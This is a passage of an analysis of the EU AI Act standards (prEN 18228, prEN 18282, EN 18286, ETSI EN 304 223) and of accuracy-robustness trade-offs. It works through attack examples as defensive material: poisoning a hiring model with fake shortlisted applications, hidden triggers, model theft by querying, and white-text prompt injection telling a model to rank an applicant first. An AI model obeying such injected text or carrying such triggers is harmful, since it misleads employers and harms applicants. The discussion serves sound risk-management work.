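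ISO/IEC 42001 takes its concept of risk from ISO 31000, whereas the Act needs the one in Guide 51. The JRC brief describes "fundamental differences" between managing risks to an organisation's objectives and addressing risks to individuals. These differences matter most when an AI system harms a person without harming the company that uses it. If hiring software wrongly rejects a qualified applicant who never learns why, the applicant misses out on a job, but the company may not notice any loss. ISO/IEC 42001 does require organisations to assess how their AI systems affect individuals and society, but the results feed into a risk assessment that the organisation aligns with its own objectives.

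The standard also applies to organisations, while the Act regulates products. A certificate can show that the software company reviews its models every quarter and trains its staff, but not that the valve closes when it should.

Hallensleben also objects that ISO/IEC 42001 concentrates on good practice, while the Act needs requirements that authorities can measure and enforce. According to adamleonsmith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the ban on arbitrary choices also rules out letting a provider select from a list of controls. Both ISO/IEC 42001 and its information security counterpart, ISO/IEC 27001, let a company leave out a listed control if it records a justification.

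Under the Commission's standardisation request, harmonised standards may build on international standards only if those standards are consistent with the Act's definitions, objectives and requirements.

Agreeing on a replacement was difficult. The draft of EN 18286 failed its first national vote in January 2026 because too few countries supported it and they represented too small a share of the population. ETUC counted 1,288 comments on the draft.

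ISO/IEC 42001 remains useful to companies that have already adopted it. The final text of EN 18286 maps the AI Act's obligations to ISO/IEC 42001, and *BS EN 18286:2026*, a guide from the British standards body BSI, recommends that those companies use the mapping. CEN and CENELEC also put ISO/IEC 42001 to a vote for adoption as a European standard, and BSI now calls it BS EN ISO/IEC 42001. The letters EN may mislead buyers, because JTC 21 does not intend the standard to be harmonised under the Act and following it gives no presumption of conformity.

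### The steps of the draft risk management standard

prEN 18228, the draft standard on risk management, follows the product safety tradition. Its enquiry draft dates from May 2026, and the German comment period listed by DIN (2026) ended on 11 November, so the text may still change. A public sample of the draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), contains the scope, many of the definitions and a contents list that gives the order of the steps. The order closely resembles that of ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, from which the draft also takes a definition.

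Risk acceptability criteria are the rules by which a provider decides that a remaining risk is low enough. The clauses on these criteria come before the clauses on analysis, which makes it harder for a provider to fit the criteria to its results. Management is responsible for the policy behind the criteria. The provider needs one set of criteria for individual risks and another for the total risk.

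The analysis begins with the system's intended purpose. For the valve software, this might be to monitor certain types of sensor at plants with a staffed control room. The provider then considers reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the draft defines as use outside the intended purpose that can result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. A note adds that misuse "can be intentional or unintentional". For example, an operator tired of false alarms might deliberately feed the software old readings to stop them, without wishing anybody harm.

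It is less clear whether foreseeable misuse covers outside attackers. Under another note, foreseeable behaviour includes that of "all types of relevant users", and an intruder is not a user in the ordinary sense. The word "includes" leaves room for intruders, but a provider could read the definition without thinking of them. The line between users and attackers is also blurred in practice. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) points out that casual users sometimes give systems hostile inputs out of curiosity or for amusement.

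Next, the provider works out how the system could hurt someone. Product safety engineers treat this as a chain of events:

- A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as contaminated water.
- A risk scenario connects the hazard to people. For instance, a faulty sensor could make the software leave the valve open.
- A hazardous situation exists once people are exposed, in this case when the contaminated water is in the mains.
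- The harm is the illness that follows.

In estimation, the provider assigns each chain a probability and a severity. Medical device engineers often split the probability into the chance that the hazardous situation arises and the chance that it then causes harm. If contaminated water reaches the mains once in 200 years, and one such event in five makes people seriously ill, the estimate is one outbreak in 1,000 years. The provider then compares this estimate with the criteria it has set.

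If the risk is too high, the provider applies a hierarchy of controls in the order set by Article 9 of the Act. The provider first removes or reduces the risk through design, as far as technically feasible. It then adds protective measures against the remaining risk, and finally informs and, where appropriate, trains the deployer. For example, a supplier that could make the valve close whenever a sensor fails should not rely on a warning in the manual instead.

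The provider checks that the controls work and evaluates the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the controls in place. It evaluates each residual risk separately and then all of them together, because small risks add up. Twenty independent hazards that each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an outbreak in a given year have a combined chance of about 2%. After release, the provider keeps collecting and reviewing information and acts on it where necessary.

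The draft's scope requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Two suppliers of valve software could therefore both follow the standard even if one accepted an outbreak every 1,000 years and the other accepted one every 100. One annex covers the objective evidence behind the criteria, which should at least help an authority challenge the second supplier. Another covers criteria for interference with fundamental rights, where providers have no obvious equivalent to counting illnesses.

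The draft is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". Damage to property, including data, counts only if it can affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. In February 2026 ETUC still described the covered risks as having potential impacts on organisations and markets, but reported that a revised scope was awaiting approval. The narrower scope fits the Act's definition of risk better, but it excludes losses that a security engineer would rank among the most serious, such as the theft of a model that is never used to harm anyone.

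### Why a failure rate does not measure the risk of attack

Lin and colleagues use a message sent over a noisy line to explain the difference between accident and attack. The sender attaches a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, so that the receiver can tell whether noise has garbled it. With a typical 32-bit checksum, random garbling goes unnoticed about once in four billion cases. But someone who deliberately alters the message can always avoid detection by calculating a new checksum to match. Detecting deliberate changes requires a code calculated with a secret key.

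Qi and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI. Even if a failure occurs by accident only once in a million times, an attacker may be able to cause it on every attempt.

Suppose the valve software takes one reading a minute and the water is contaminated for one ten-hour period each year, or 600 readings (all the figures in this example are invented). An unusual combination of sensor values, which occurs by chance once in a million readings, makes contaminated water look clean. We would then expect the software to misread contaminated water 600 divided by a million, or 0.0006, times a year. That is about once in 1,700 years, and even then the valve would probably stay open for only a minute, until the next reading, so few safety engineers would object.

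An attacker who knows the combination and can write to the sensor feed can send it 600 times in a row, which keeps the valve open for ten hours. This changes the severity of the harm as well as its probability, because a minute of contaminated water might make nobody ill, while ten hours might put many people in hospital.

A backup system may reduce risk less than expected if it runs a similar model to the main system, because the same false readings may make both fail. Two systems that each fail once in a million readings would fail together once in a million million readings if their failures were independent. The attacker can also choose when to cause the failure, for instance by waiting until the water is contaminated or by contaminating it.

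The risk from an attack has to include the attacker's decision to try:

risk = chance of an attempt × chance that the attempt succeeds × severity

Measuring severity in minutes of contaminated supply, the risk at the waterworks might develop like this:

| Situation | Chance of an attempt in a year | Chance of success | Expected minutes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly anyone knows of the weakness | 2% | 10% | 1.2 |
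| Someone publishes the combination | 20% | 80% | 96 |
| The supplier installs a fix | 20% | 5% | 6 |
| Attackers find a way around the fix | 20% | 60% | 72 |

Even in the first row, the expected exposure is 2,000 times the 0.0006 minutes from random misreadings, and it rises eightyfold over the later rows without any change to the software. A test on ordinary readings would give about the same failure rate in all four rows.

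Publishing an exploit (a working method of attack) makes attacks more likely to succeed because attackers no longer have to find the weakness themselves. It also makes attempts more likely, since people who lacked the skill can now try. Publishing a defence helps other suppliers protect their systems and may lead some attackers to give up or move to an easier target, but skilled attackers will adapt.

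The terms also depend on each other. Attackers prefer targets where they expect to succeed and cause large damage, so higher severity can increase the number of attempts. The likelihood of a storm, by contrast, does not depend on whether the waterworks serves a hospital. Attacks on different plants are also linked. If 1,000 plants use the same software, their random misreadings will be scattered over the years, but a published exploit puts all the plants at risk in the same week.

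Qi and colleagues conclude that risk estimates based on past data work better for accidents than for attacks. Accidental risks stay fairly stable once engineers have identified them, although rare surprises still occur. Attackers keep changing their methods and look for the weakest point, so security engineers prefer to plan for the worst case.

If a provider plans for the worst case by assuming an attacker with unlimited time and access, every attack succeeds and the provider cannot tell which one to deal with first. As a compromise, ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, lets engineers rate how feasible an attack is from the time, expertise, knowledge, equipment and opportunity it requires. They do not need to guess how many attackers there are.

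prEN 18228 defines risk by a probability, so a provider that uses it for attacks has to put something in that place. One temptation is to enter a very low figure because nobody has attacked the system yet. The draft's definition of the state of the art could encourage complacency as well, because it "does not necessarily imply the latest scientific research". That is reasonable when the question is which defences a provider must install. It would be a poor guide to which attacks to consider, since an attack published last week may already work. The duty to review new information after release should catch such cases, provided somebody at the company follows security research.

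### One risk analysis or two

A provider could treat an attack as one more cause of harm in its safety analysis. Contaminated water is equally dangerous whether a sensor broke or an attacker tampered with it, and the Act's definition of risk does not mention causes. Qi and colleagues describe how a security failure can lead to harm that falls within the scope of safety: an attacker breaks a security property, the system behaves abnormally, and people get hurt.

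A single analysis also has the same people consider competing measures, which makes it easier to weigh them against each other as Article 9(4) requires. It discourages spending on defences against attacks that could not hurt anyone. The European Commission's request supports this approach to some extent, since the Commission tells CEN and CENELEC to take account of ETSI's work on integrating security into the cybersecurity standard and, where appropriate, the other AI Act standards.

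One argument for a separate security analysis is that the methods differ. Someone trained to estimate how often sensors fail may not know how an intruder would reach the sensor feed. Qi and colleagues also worry that if researchers call for "AI safety" rules and mean security as well, policymakers who use the word more narrowly may leave security out. A US National Science Foundation research programme on safe learning systems did exclude work on defending them against adversaries.

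A stronger reason is that some assets matter even though their loss harms nobody directly. If a thief copies the valve software's model, an analysis that starts from harm may give the theft a severity of zero and go no further. But the thief can then try millions of sensor readings on the private copy, without setting off an alarm, until one fools the model, which makes a later attack more likely to succeed. A careful safety engineer could trace this path from the valve back to the theft, but a security engineer who starts with a list of assets is more likely to find it. Article 15(5) of the Act also mentions attacks on confidentiality, which a harm-based analysis can easily miss.

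Qi and colleagues make a similar argument about chatbots. From a security perspective, a safeguard has failed if an attack tricks a chatbot into explaining how to build a bomb, even if the instructions are too naive to be dangerous. Some critics dismiss such attacks for that reason, but treating them as a problem now prepares developers for more capable models, whose answers may be dangerous.

This reasoning can go too far for a product law. If a competitor steals a model and only sells cheap copies, the loss is a commercial matter for the provider, and the AI Act has little reason to regulate it. An analysis under the Act should include an asset if its loss could later contribute to harm, even indirectly.

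The JRC brief favours a separate security analysis. It describes requirements for a security risk assessment and mitigation plan as a main objective of the cybersecurity standard, and the draft standard, prEN 18282, sets out its own steps for this work. The brief also recommends setting security objectives mainly for the whole system, especially where a single component, such as the model, cannot be fully protected.

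Doing two separate analyses but making one decision would keep most of the advantages of both approaches. Security engineers would list the assets, the likely attackers and the effort each attack takes, then send every scenario that could harm people to the safety engineers. The safety engineers would estimate how severe the harm could be, and the provider would then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Providers may have to organise this themselves, because prEN 18228 lists only prEN 18229-1 as a binding reference.

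If nobody can defend an estimate of the chance of attack, the provider can instead assume that an attacker of a stated ability will succeed, and design the system to limit the damage. At the waterworks, a simple chemical sensor could be wired straight to the valve, with no AI model or network connection. If it closed the valve within five minutes, the expected contaminated supply would be 0.8 minutes a year, even with the exploit published and a 16% annual chance of a successful attack. That is less than the 1.2 minutes expected before the weakness was published.

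## What the draft AI cybersecurity standard requires

prEN 18282 is the draft standard for Article 15(5) of the AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to withstand attacks. It covers only attacks aimed at the AI itself, such as poisoning, and researchers have no dependable defence against several of them. More than any of the other drafts, it shows what happens when a committee has to write requirements while the field is still moving.

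### What experts thought feasible in 2023

Two EU bodies studied the problem before the drafting began. In *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation*, a report for the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow (2023) argued that AI is essentially software, so much of ordinary software security can be applied to it with guidance on how to do so. For instance, data poisoning is a form of data manipulation, which quality assurance standards already cover under that older name.

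But they also found that researchers were still working on adversarial examples, on how to measure robustness and on how poisoning differs in machine learning. Results were often not comparable, so it was not always clear which defence worked under which conditions. They warned that the standards for the Act might therefore still have gaps on adversarial examples and data poisoning.

Six months later, the Joint Research Centre's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023) stressed that the legal requirement applies to the whole system and not directly to the model inside it. A provider with a vulnerable model can therefore still comply if other parts of the system reduce the risk enough, as the simple chemical sensor does at the waterworks. The Centre added that this will not always work, and that compliance may not be feasible for some high-risk systems built on emerging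 AI techniques.

The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, which Bezombes and colleagues quote, named three threats (poisoned datasets, adversarial examples and model flaws) and required measures to "prevent and control for" them. In the final Act, legislators added poisoned pre-trained components and attacks on confidentiality. They also required providers, where appropriate, to detect, respond to and resolve attacks, as well as prevent and control for them. This raised the number of combinations of threat and task from six to 25, and prEN 18282 has a separate subclause for each.

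The drafters also had to work from a difficult legal text. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the Act's provisions on both subjects.

### From proposal to enquiry

BSI's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI systems* reproduces the project proposal, which is based on the March 2024 text of the Act and an early draft of the Commission's standardisation request. The project formally began on 2 October 2024, according to the German record of CEN's work, and the enquiry was due by 27 August 2025.

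The committee missed that date. In December 2025 ETUC reported that the Commission had reviewed the working draft and listed improvements needed before it could become a harmonised standard. The list is not public, but it probably included the level of detail in the technical requirements, which was among the main problems officials had found across all the drafts earlier that year.

The drafting team responded by rewriting the whole document. It hoped to have a new version before Christmas and to resolve comments on it by the end of January 2026. The enquiry opened on 7 May, more than eight months after the due date. By then, the new version had presumably passed the Commission's check well enough to go forward.

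According to CEN's stage dates, the enquiry ended on 6 July 2026, although the German public could comment until 15 July. No result was public by early December. CEN's catalogue forecasts publication on 12 January 2027, about six months after the enquiry. This doesn't show whether the draft passed the vote, because EN 18286 was also published about six months after its enquiry, despite failing the vote.

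The result of the enquiry vote on prEN 18282 matters for the standard's content as well as its date. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the committee can skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry and leave the comments for the next version. If the vote was positive, a mistake that a national body pointed out in June could therefore remain in the published standard. A negative vote would at least give the drafters a reason to correct it now.

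The draft standard takes its definitions of data poisoning and model theft, with small changes, from a draft of ISO/IEC 27090, an international guide to security threats against AI. According to ISO27001security, the final version of that guide was published in October 2026, three months after the enquiry closed. The drafters will have to check that the borrowed definitions still match the final version.

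### The steps of the method

CEN sells the full draft. Its free sample contains the introduction, the scope, most of the definitions and a contents list. These show the order of the work but not the wording of the requirements. Suppose a company supplies software that ranks job applicants.

The supplier first identifies what the software is for, where it runs and which assets need protection. These assets might include past applications used for training, the model's weights and the instructions that configure it. A two-page annex on AI-specific assets is the only binding annex, which should make these assets harder to overlook.

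The supplier next identifies vulnerabilities. If it retrains the model every quarter on employers' decisions, anyone who can influence those decisions can influence the model. The supplier then identifies threats, such as a business that sells CVs and would profit from a secret way to get them to the top of the ranking. It works out which of the resulting risks are relevant, decides whether they are acceptable and chooses measures against them.

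The standard then requires testing, with separate clauses for poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality and the exploitation of the model or algorithm. Another clause covers tests that combine attacks, including red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. Certain events in the system's life trigger new tests. Finally, the supplier must document each step, including what it tells employers in the instructions for use.

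This is a conventional security analysis, and only the measures and the tests depend on unsettled research. The earlier steps are difficult because CEN's draft defines risk in two ways. It repeats the Act's definition but also defines "cybersecurity risk for AI systems" as a potential for loss or disruption. A note to the second definition mentions harm "to an organization". Another note describes the definitions in other EU laws as "slightly different", but they differ more than that. A supplier that uses only the security definition may never consider the harm to an applicant whom the system wrongly ranks last.

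The drafters seem to have seen this danger. Their introduction mentions harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, and presents the method as an input to the provider's overall risk management, not a separate system. A clause on risk acceptance also links the results to the risk controls for the whole system. The two definitions can therefore coexist, provided that clause makes the provider assess how a security finding could affect people.

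The draft leaves a larger gap by excluding conventional cybersecurity. If an intruder steals an administrator's password and edits the ranking by hand, the attack exploits no AI-specific weakness, so it falls outside the draft but still within Article 15(5), which covers attempts to alter a system's outputs through any of its vulnerabilities. The version of the Commission's request that BSI reproduces also included vulnerabilities in the underlying computer infrastructure.

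The drafters narrowed the scope because good standards for passwords and servers already exist and repeating them would have taken more time. But the draft has no binding references to other standards, so a provider can follow it without using any of them. The provider has to show in another way that it meets the cybersecurity requirements the draft leaves out, for instance by meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements, as Recital 77 of the EU AI Act allows.

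The narrow scope also does not fit well with the Joint Research Centre's 2023 advice, which was to make up for weak models with protection elsewhere in the system. Some of that protection is specific to AI, such as a filter that checks inputs before they reach the model, but much of it is ordinary engineering, such as access rights, which the draft leaves to others.

### The five families of threat

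The draft follows the families in Article 15(5) closely. Its definitions, applied to the hiring software, give roughly this:

| Family | What happens | In the hiring software |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Someone manipulates the data the model learns from or looks up while running | Fake applications enter the training data |
| Model poisoning | Someone tampers with the model, its training process or a pre-trained component | A downloaded language model contains a hidden trigger |
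| Evasion | Someone prepares an input that the model gets wrong | An applicant words a weak CV so that it ranks first |
| Confidentiality attacks | Someone extracts training data, the model or its hidden instructions | A rival submits thousands of CVs and builds a copy of the model from the scores |
| Model flaws | Someone exploits a weakness in the model's design or implementation | Any CV over a certain length receives the top score |

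Some of the draft's definitions need more work. It defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation" that causes a significantly different and unwanted result. The Act does not limit the size of the change. Research on image classifiers focused on small changes because they are easy to measure, but a job applicant trying to fool a CV-screening system can rewrite the entire CV. The draft's definition of model evasion is broad enough to cover this, and the heading of the relevant clause includes both terms. Even so, a provider could test only small changes and argue that it had dealt with adversarial examples.

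Model flaws are odd for a different reason, which is that they are weaknesses, while the other families are attacks. A weakness may sit in a model for years without anyone exploiting it. The draft defines a flaw as a weakness "that is exploited", but adds in a note that flaws exist independently of attacks. Under the definition alone, a weakness that a supplier finds before anyone exploits it is not yet a flaw. The note is surely closer to what the drafters meant, because measures to prevent exploitation have to come before it happens.

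The draft does not treat attacks on availability as a separate family, and none of its 25 subclauses is devoted to them, probably because the Act's list of attack families omits them. Bezombes and colleagues describe one such attack, "sponge examples", which are inputs built to make a model compute for so long that it stops serving anyone else. A provider should still consider these attacks, because the draft's definition of an incident includes lost availability.

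### Data poisoning through all five tasks

The clause on data poisoning is about two pages long. The example below applies the five tasks to the hiring software. The measures and figures are invented, and a real provider might choose others.

Each quarter, the supplier retrains its model on 20,000 applications and the employers' decisions about them. Employers shortlist about 10%. A business that sells CVs opens several employer accounts, posts jobs, sends itself 200 weak applications that all mention a made-up certificate, and shortlists every one. The fake applications are 1% of the data, but nothing else in them explains their success, so the model learns that the certificate is valuable. The business then sells the certificate to real applicants, who rank above better candidates.

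An ordinary accuracy test would probably miss this. If the supplier tests the model on older applications, the results barely change because none of those applications mentions the certificate. If the supplier tests it on a sample from the same quarter, the model's answers on the fake applications count as correct because the decisions attached to them are fake too, and measured accuracy may even rise slightly.

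To prevent the attack, the supplier could train only on decisions from employers whose identity it has checked, and limit each account to 20 applications a quarter. The attacker would then need ten verified accounts instead of a few anonymous ones. Bezombes and colleagues recommend tools that verify where data comes from and that nobody changed it in transit. Checking for changes would not help here, because the fake applications arrive exactly as the attacker wrote them.

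**Detect.** CEN's draft bases detection on monitoring, the characteristics of the data and departures from expected behaviour. A phrase that appears 200 times in one quarter, always in shortlisted applications, should stand out. An attacker who needs only five applications is much harder to find. If 10% of applications are shortlisted, the chance that a harmless phrase's five applications are all shortlisted is 1 in 100,000. In data with 100,000 phrases that each appear five times, about one harmless phrase will therefore have a perfect record. The supplier can also add suspicious phrases to ordinary CVs and check whether their ranking rises sharply.

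To respond to a suspected attack, the supplier could suspend the accounts, restore the previous quarter's model and warn the employers affected. Restoring that model works only if the attack didn't compromise it too. If the attack began a year ago, the supplier needs to know which data went into each version to find a clean one. Bezombes and colleagues found that tracing data and AI components throughout their lifecycle was still largely unaddressed in practice.

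**Resolve.** The supplier has to retrain from a version of the model that was not trained on the fake applications, because deleting them from the database does not remove what the model learned from them. The supplier also has to confirm that the certificate no longer affects the ranking and close the route by which the data came in. Applicants who lost an interview in the meantime need some remedy too, although this is more a matter for risk management than for security.

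In the draft, **control** means limiting or containing the consequences of attacks over time, so that the system can keep running within acceptable risk. For example, the supplier could release each new model to a few employers first and have recruiters read a random sample of low-ranked applications. Neither measure requires knowing how the next attacker will work, so control is perhaps the most useful of the five tasks when research on the others is immature.

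The tasks overlap, and an assessor might file some of these measures under a different heading. The structure is still useful because it keeps suppliers from stopping at prevention, which is tempting when they want to market a product as secure. However, a filter that rejects unusual applications may also reject genuine applicants with unusual careers.

### Generative AI, attacker knowledge and acceptance criteria

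The contents list shows roughly how much the drafters had to offer on each subject. In the German edition of CEN's draft, the clause on threats to generative AI, including large language models, takes up less than a page and has no separate headings for the five tasks.

The main threat of this kind is prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions contained in text it should treat as data. For example, an applicant might add a line of white text on a white background telling the model to rank them first. The draft calls the attack indirect prompt injection if the instructions arrive in a document or web page, and direct prompt injection if the attacker types them in. The hidden line could also count as evasion, and arguably as data poisoning, since the draft's definition of data poisoning includes data the system uses while running. A provider needs to know which clause applies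 because each family of threats has different measures.

The clause is short for good reasons, since the five families apply to language models too and a long list of current attacks would soon go out of date. But language models receive instructions and data as one stream of text, and the injection defences that researchers have tested against adaptive attackers have mostly failed. A supplier of a newer hiring tool may well find that the shortest clause covers its most serious threat. The best available protection is probably the kind the Joint Research Centre described, outside the model. For instance, the supplier could give the model only the text a human reader would see, or have recruiters check the top of the list before inviting anyone.

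Assumptions about the attacker's knowledge also get less than a page, though they can decide whether a model passes a test. A tester who has the model's weights can calculate which change to a CV would raise its score most. A tester who sees only scores has to find that change by trial and error, and one who learns only whether an applicant got an interview has even less information. A model that fails when the tester has its weights could therefore pass when the tester sees only interview decisions.

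Ordinary applicants are in the last position, so a supplier might reasonably test for that. But the business that sells CVs sees the results of thousands of applications, and if the supplier built its product on a freely downloadable model, anyone can study a closely related one. Cryptographers avoid having to judge how much an attacker knows by assuming that the attacker knows everything except a secret key. Machine learning has no equivalent of the key, so a provider that assumed full knowledge would often have to report that the attack succeeded.

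A workable rule would base the assumption about attacker knowledge on the supplier's other findings. If confidentiality tests show that outsiders can copy the model with a few thousand queries, the supplier should assume in its adversarial tests that attackers have a copy. The draft already contains what this rule needs, since it covers model theft and attacker knowledge in neighbouring clauses.

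The acceptance criteria for all these tests share a page with five other headings, so they are unlikely to run to more than a few paragraphs. That is very little room to cover five families of threat in uses ranging from hiring to water supply. The draft most likely leaves the provider to set and justify its own criteria, as prEN 18228 does for acceptable risk.

### The promise of objective criteria

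According to its scope, prEN 18282 is to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal. The original proposal already contained this sentence, before anyone had written the criteria.

It is possible to write an objective criterion for the fake certificate. The supplier would add each of the 100,000 rare phrases in its training data to an ordinary application, one at a time, and the model would pass if no phrase raised the application by more than ten places in a hundred. Any laboratory could repeat this test and get the same result. Testing a random sample of 3,000 phrases would take less work but give little protection, because the sample would include the poisoned phrase only 3% of the time.

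An attacker who knew of the test could make the trigger a combination of two phrases. There are about five billion pairs, too many for the supplier to try on every new model. The supplier could use a cleverer search to look for suspicious pairs, but the result would then depend on how good the search is. The criterion would still be objective in the sense that two laboratories would agree on the verdict, but the verdict would no longer show whether the model was safe from poisoning.

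The public text gives some reasons to expect less from the standard than its scope suggests. The headings "Required outcomes" and "Acceptance criteria" are a good sign, but the introduction allows a provider to replace techniques that are "not reasonably attainable" with alternative measures if it can justify them in the technical documentation. It does not explain whether "reasonably" refers to the state of research or to the provider's budget. A small supplier could argue that it could not afford a defence, and an assessor would need some other rule to decide whether that is a valid justification. This ambiguity is hard to reconcile with the Commission's checklist, under which wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices.

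The exception is still defensible. The drafters admit that techniques "cannot be equally mature" for every type of system, and demanding a defence that does not exist would be worse. But the introduction omits a possibility that the Joint Research Centre raised in 2023, that for some systems no adequate combination of measures exists. In that case, the provider should keep the system off the market, or at least redesign it, and should not be able to avoid this by documenting a weak alternative well.

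The drafters may have had doubts about the promise. The German record of the project contains another, undated scope, which omits the sentence on objective criteria and applies to AI systems generally, though primarily to high-risk ones. If this scope is newer than the enquiry draft, the committee may be about to drop the promise. If it is older, the committee dropped the sentence once and then put it back.

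### How ETSI EN 304 223 compares

A provider that does not want to wait can already use EN 304 223, a European standard published by the standards body ETSI that sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. It is not limited to the Act's high-risk systems. According to Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems*, national standards bodies approved it, and ETSI intends it for use beyond Europe.

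The ETSI standard has 13 principles across five phases, according to IoT Insider: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. The threats are familiar ones, such as data poisoning and indirect prompt injection, both listed in Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI*. But ETSI groups its requirements by what an organisation does at each phase, while prEN 18282 groups its measures by attack.

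According to Management Solutions' *AI cybersecurity standard (ETSI EN 304 223)*, the ETSI standard's development phase involves keeping an accurate record of assets, restricting access, protecting third-party components, testing robustness in a structured way and making datasets, models and prompts traceable. All of these measures would help the hiring software's supplier. Traceable datasets would let it find out which models had learned from the fake applications, and access control is part of the conventional security that prEN 18282 leaves out. But the measures don't cover how to look for a poisoned phrase or how to decide when the search has been thorough enough.

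Baseline requirements like these were easier to agree on because they set out good practice and leave the unsettled questions to the organisation. But they have less legal value for the same supplier. The Commission has not cited EN 304 223 in support of the AI Act, so following it creates no presumption of conformity with Article 15(5). The supplier can present its use of the standard as evidence of good practice, but would still have to make its own case that its defences against poisoning are appropriate to the risk.

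## Trade-offs inside the model between accuracy, robustness and confidentiality

Article 15 of the AI Act requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity from the same system, but JTC 21 is writing a separate document on each. Some protective measures, such as a filter on incoming data, leave the trained model unchanged. Others change how the model learns, so improving accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity can reduce one of the others.

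The best-studied example is adversarial training, a common defence against adversarial examples. During training, the developer searches for the small change to each input that most increases the model's error, then adjusts the model to get the altered input right. Researchers call the resulting model "robust", but the Act treats adversarial examples under cybersecurity, so "accuracy under attack" is a clearer name for what adversarial training improves.

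### A task where the trade-off is unavoidable

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple task on which no training method can achieve both high accuracy and high accuracy under attack. Each example is labelled +1 or −1 with equal probability. It has one strong feature, which equals the label with probability p and is otherwise its opposite. It also has d weak features, each drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on a small number η if the label is +1 and on −η if the label is −1.

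A single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all of them is very informative because averaging reduces the noise without moving the centre. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, the average is centred three standard deviations from zero and has the right sign about 99.9% of the time.

The attacker may change every feature by up to 2η, here 0.06. This is far too little to disguise a strong feature whose value is 1 or −1, but it can move the centre of every weak feature from η to −η, where it would be for the opposite label. A classifier that averages the weak features falls from 99.9% accuracy to about 0.1%. One that uses only the strong feature has accuracy p with or without an attack.

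Combining the two kinds of feature does not solve the problem. If a classifier's standard accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its accuracy under attack is at most pδ/(1 − p). For p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 19%, which a count of 10,000 examples can explain:

- The strong feature is wrong in 500 examples. A classifier with 99% accuracy makes at most 100 mistakes, so it gets at least 400 of these right. In other words, when the features conflict, it follows the weak ones at least 80% of the time.
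- After the attack, the other 9,500 examples show the same kind of conflict, but now the weak features are wrong. The classifier can't tell the difference, follows the weak features at least 80% of the time and gets at most 1,900 right.
- In the original 500, both kinds of feature now point to the wrong label. A classifier that used up its 100 mistakes on conflicts gets all of these wrong, which leaves 1,900 correct answers out of 10,000.

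A provider that accepts 96% standard accuracy raises the limit to 76%, and at 95% the two accuracies can be equal.

The proof assumes that the strong feature is imperfect, that the weak features overlap between the two labels, and that the attacker can shift all the weak features at once by at least 2η. It does not assume a shortage of data, so collecting more examples would not help. In experiments with real images, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could improve ordinary accuracy when training data were scarce, especially on handwritten digits. The benefit disappeared as the training set grew, and accuracy eventually fell below that of ordinary training.

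### Whether real data have this problem

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that real images are different. They measured how far apart the classes are in four image collections. In CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, any two training images from different classes differ by at least 0.212 in some colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Experiments usually let an attacker change each value by at most 0.031.

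An attacked image therefore stays within 0.031 of its own class and at least 0.181 from every other class. A classifier that always chose the nearest class would be right with or without the attack. Yang and colleagues prove that such a classifier exists whenever the classes are far enough apart. The task constructed by Tsipras and colleagues does not meet this condition, because the tails of the bell curves overlap.

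The proof does not explain how to train the classifier, which depends on the location of every possible image of each class. The networks that Yang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 still showed a large trade-off. Ordinary training gave 93.8% accuracy on unaltered test images and 0% under attack, while adversarial training gave 83.5% and 43.5%. The adversarially trained network reached about 93% under attack on its own training images, so much of its robustness did not carry over to new images.

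Better training narrowed the gap. One experiment on photographs of house numbers added dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to discourage memorisation. Accuracy rose from 91.9% to 94.1%, and accuracy under attack rose from 54.4% to 62.4%. Because both rose, the original network had not reached a limit where improving one must reduce the other. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that work well on new data.

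This reply is convincing for tidy image collections but less so for many high-risk systems. Employers can make different decisions on two nearly identical job applications, so the classes in hiring data may touch or overlap. Drafters don't have to settle the dispute, but they should avoid writing a fixed allowance for lost accuracy into a standard, because it would soon be too generous if training methods cause most of the loss.

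### Accuracy lost in practice

Papers on adversarial training usually report the defended model's accuracy, but not what it would have been without the defence. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes this comparison for 186 defended image classifiers from a public leaderboard. The last column of the table below gives the average loss of accuracy compared with an undefended network of the same or a similar design.

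| Test | Models | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, limited change to each value | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, limited total change | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 |

About half the comparisons use a similar network because nobody had published a figure for the exact design. With exact matches only, the average losses range from 4 to 14 points. Some defended models also had extra training data, which probably hides part of the loss. The models date from 2018 to 2024, and later ones tend to do better. Average accuracy on ImageNet rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024.

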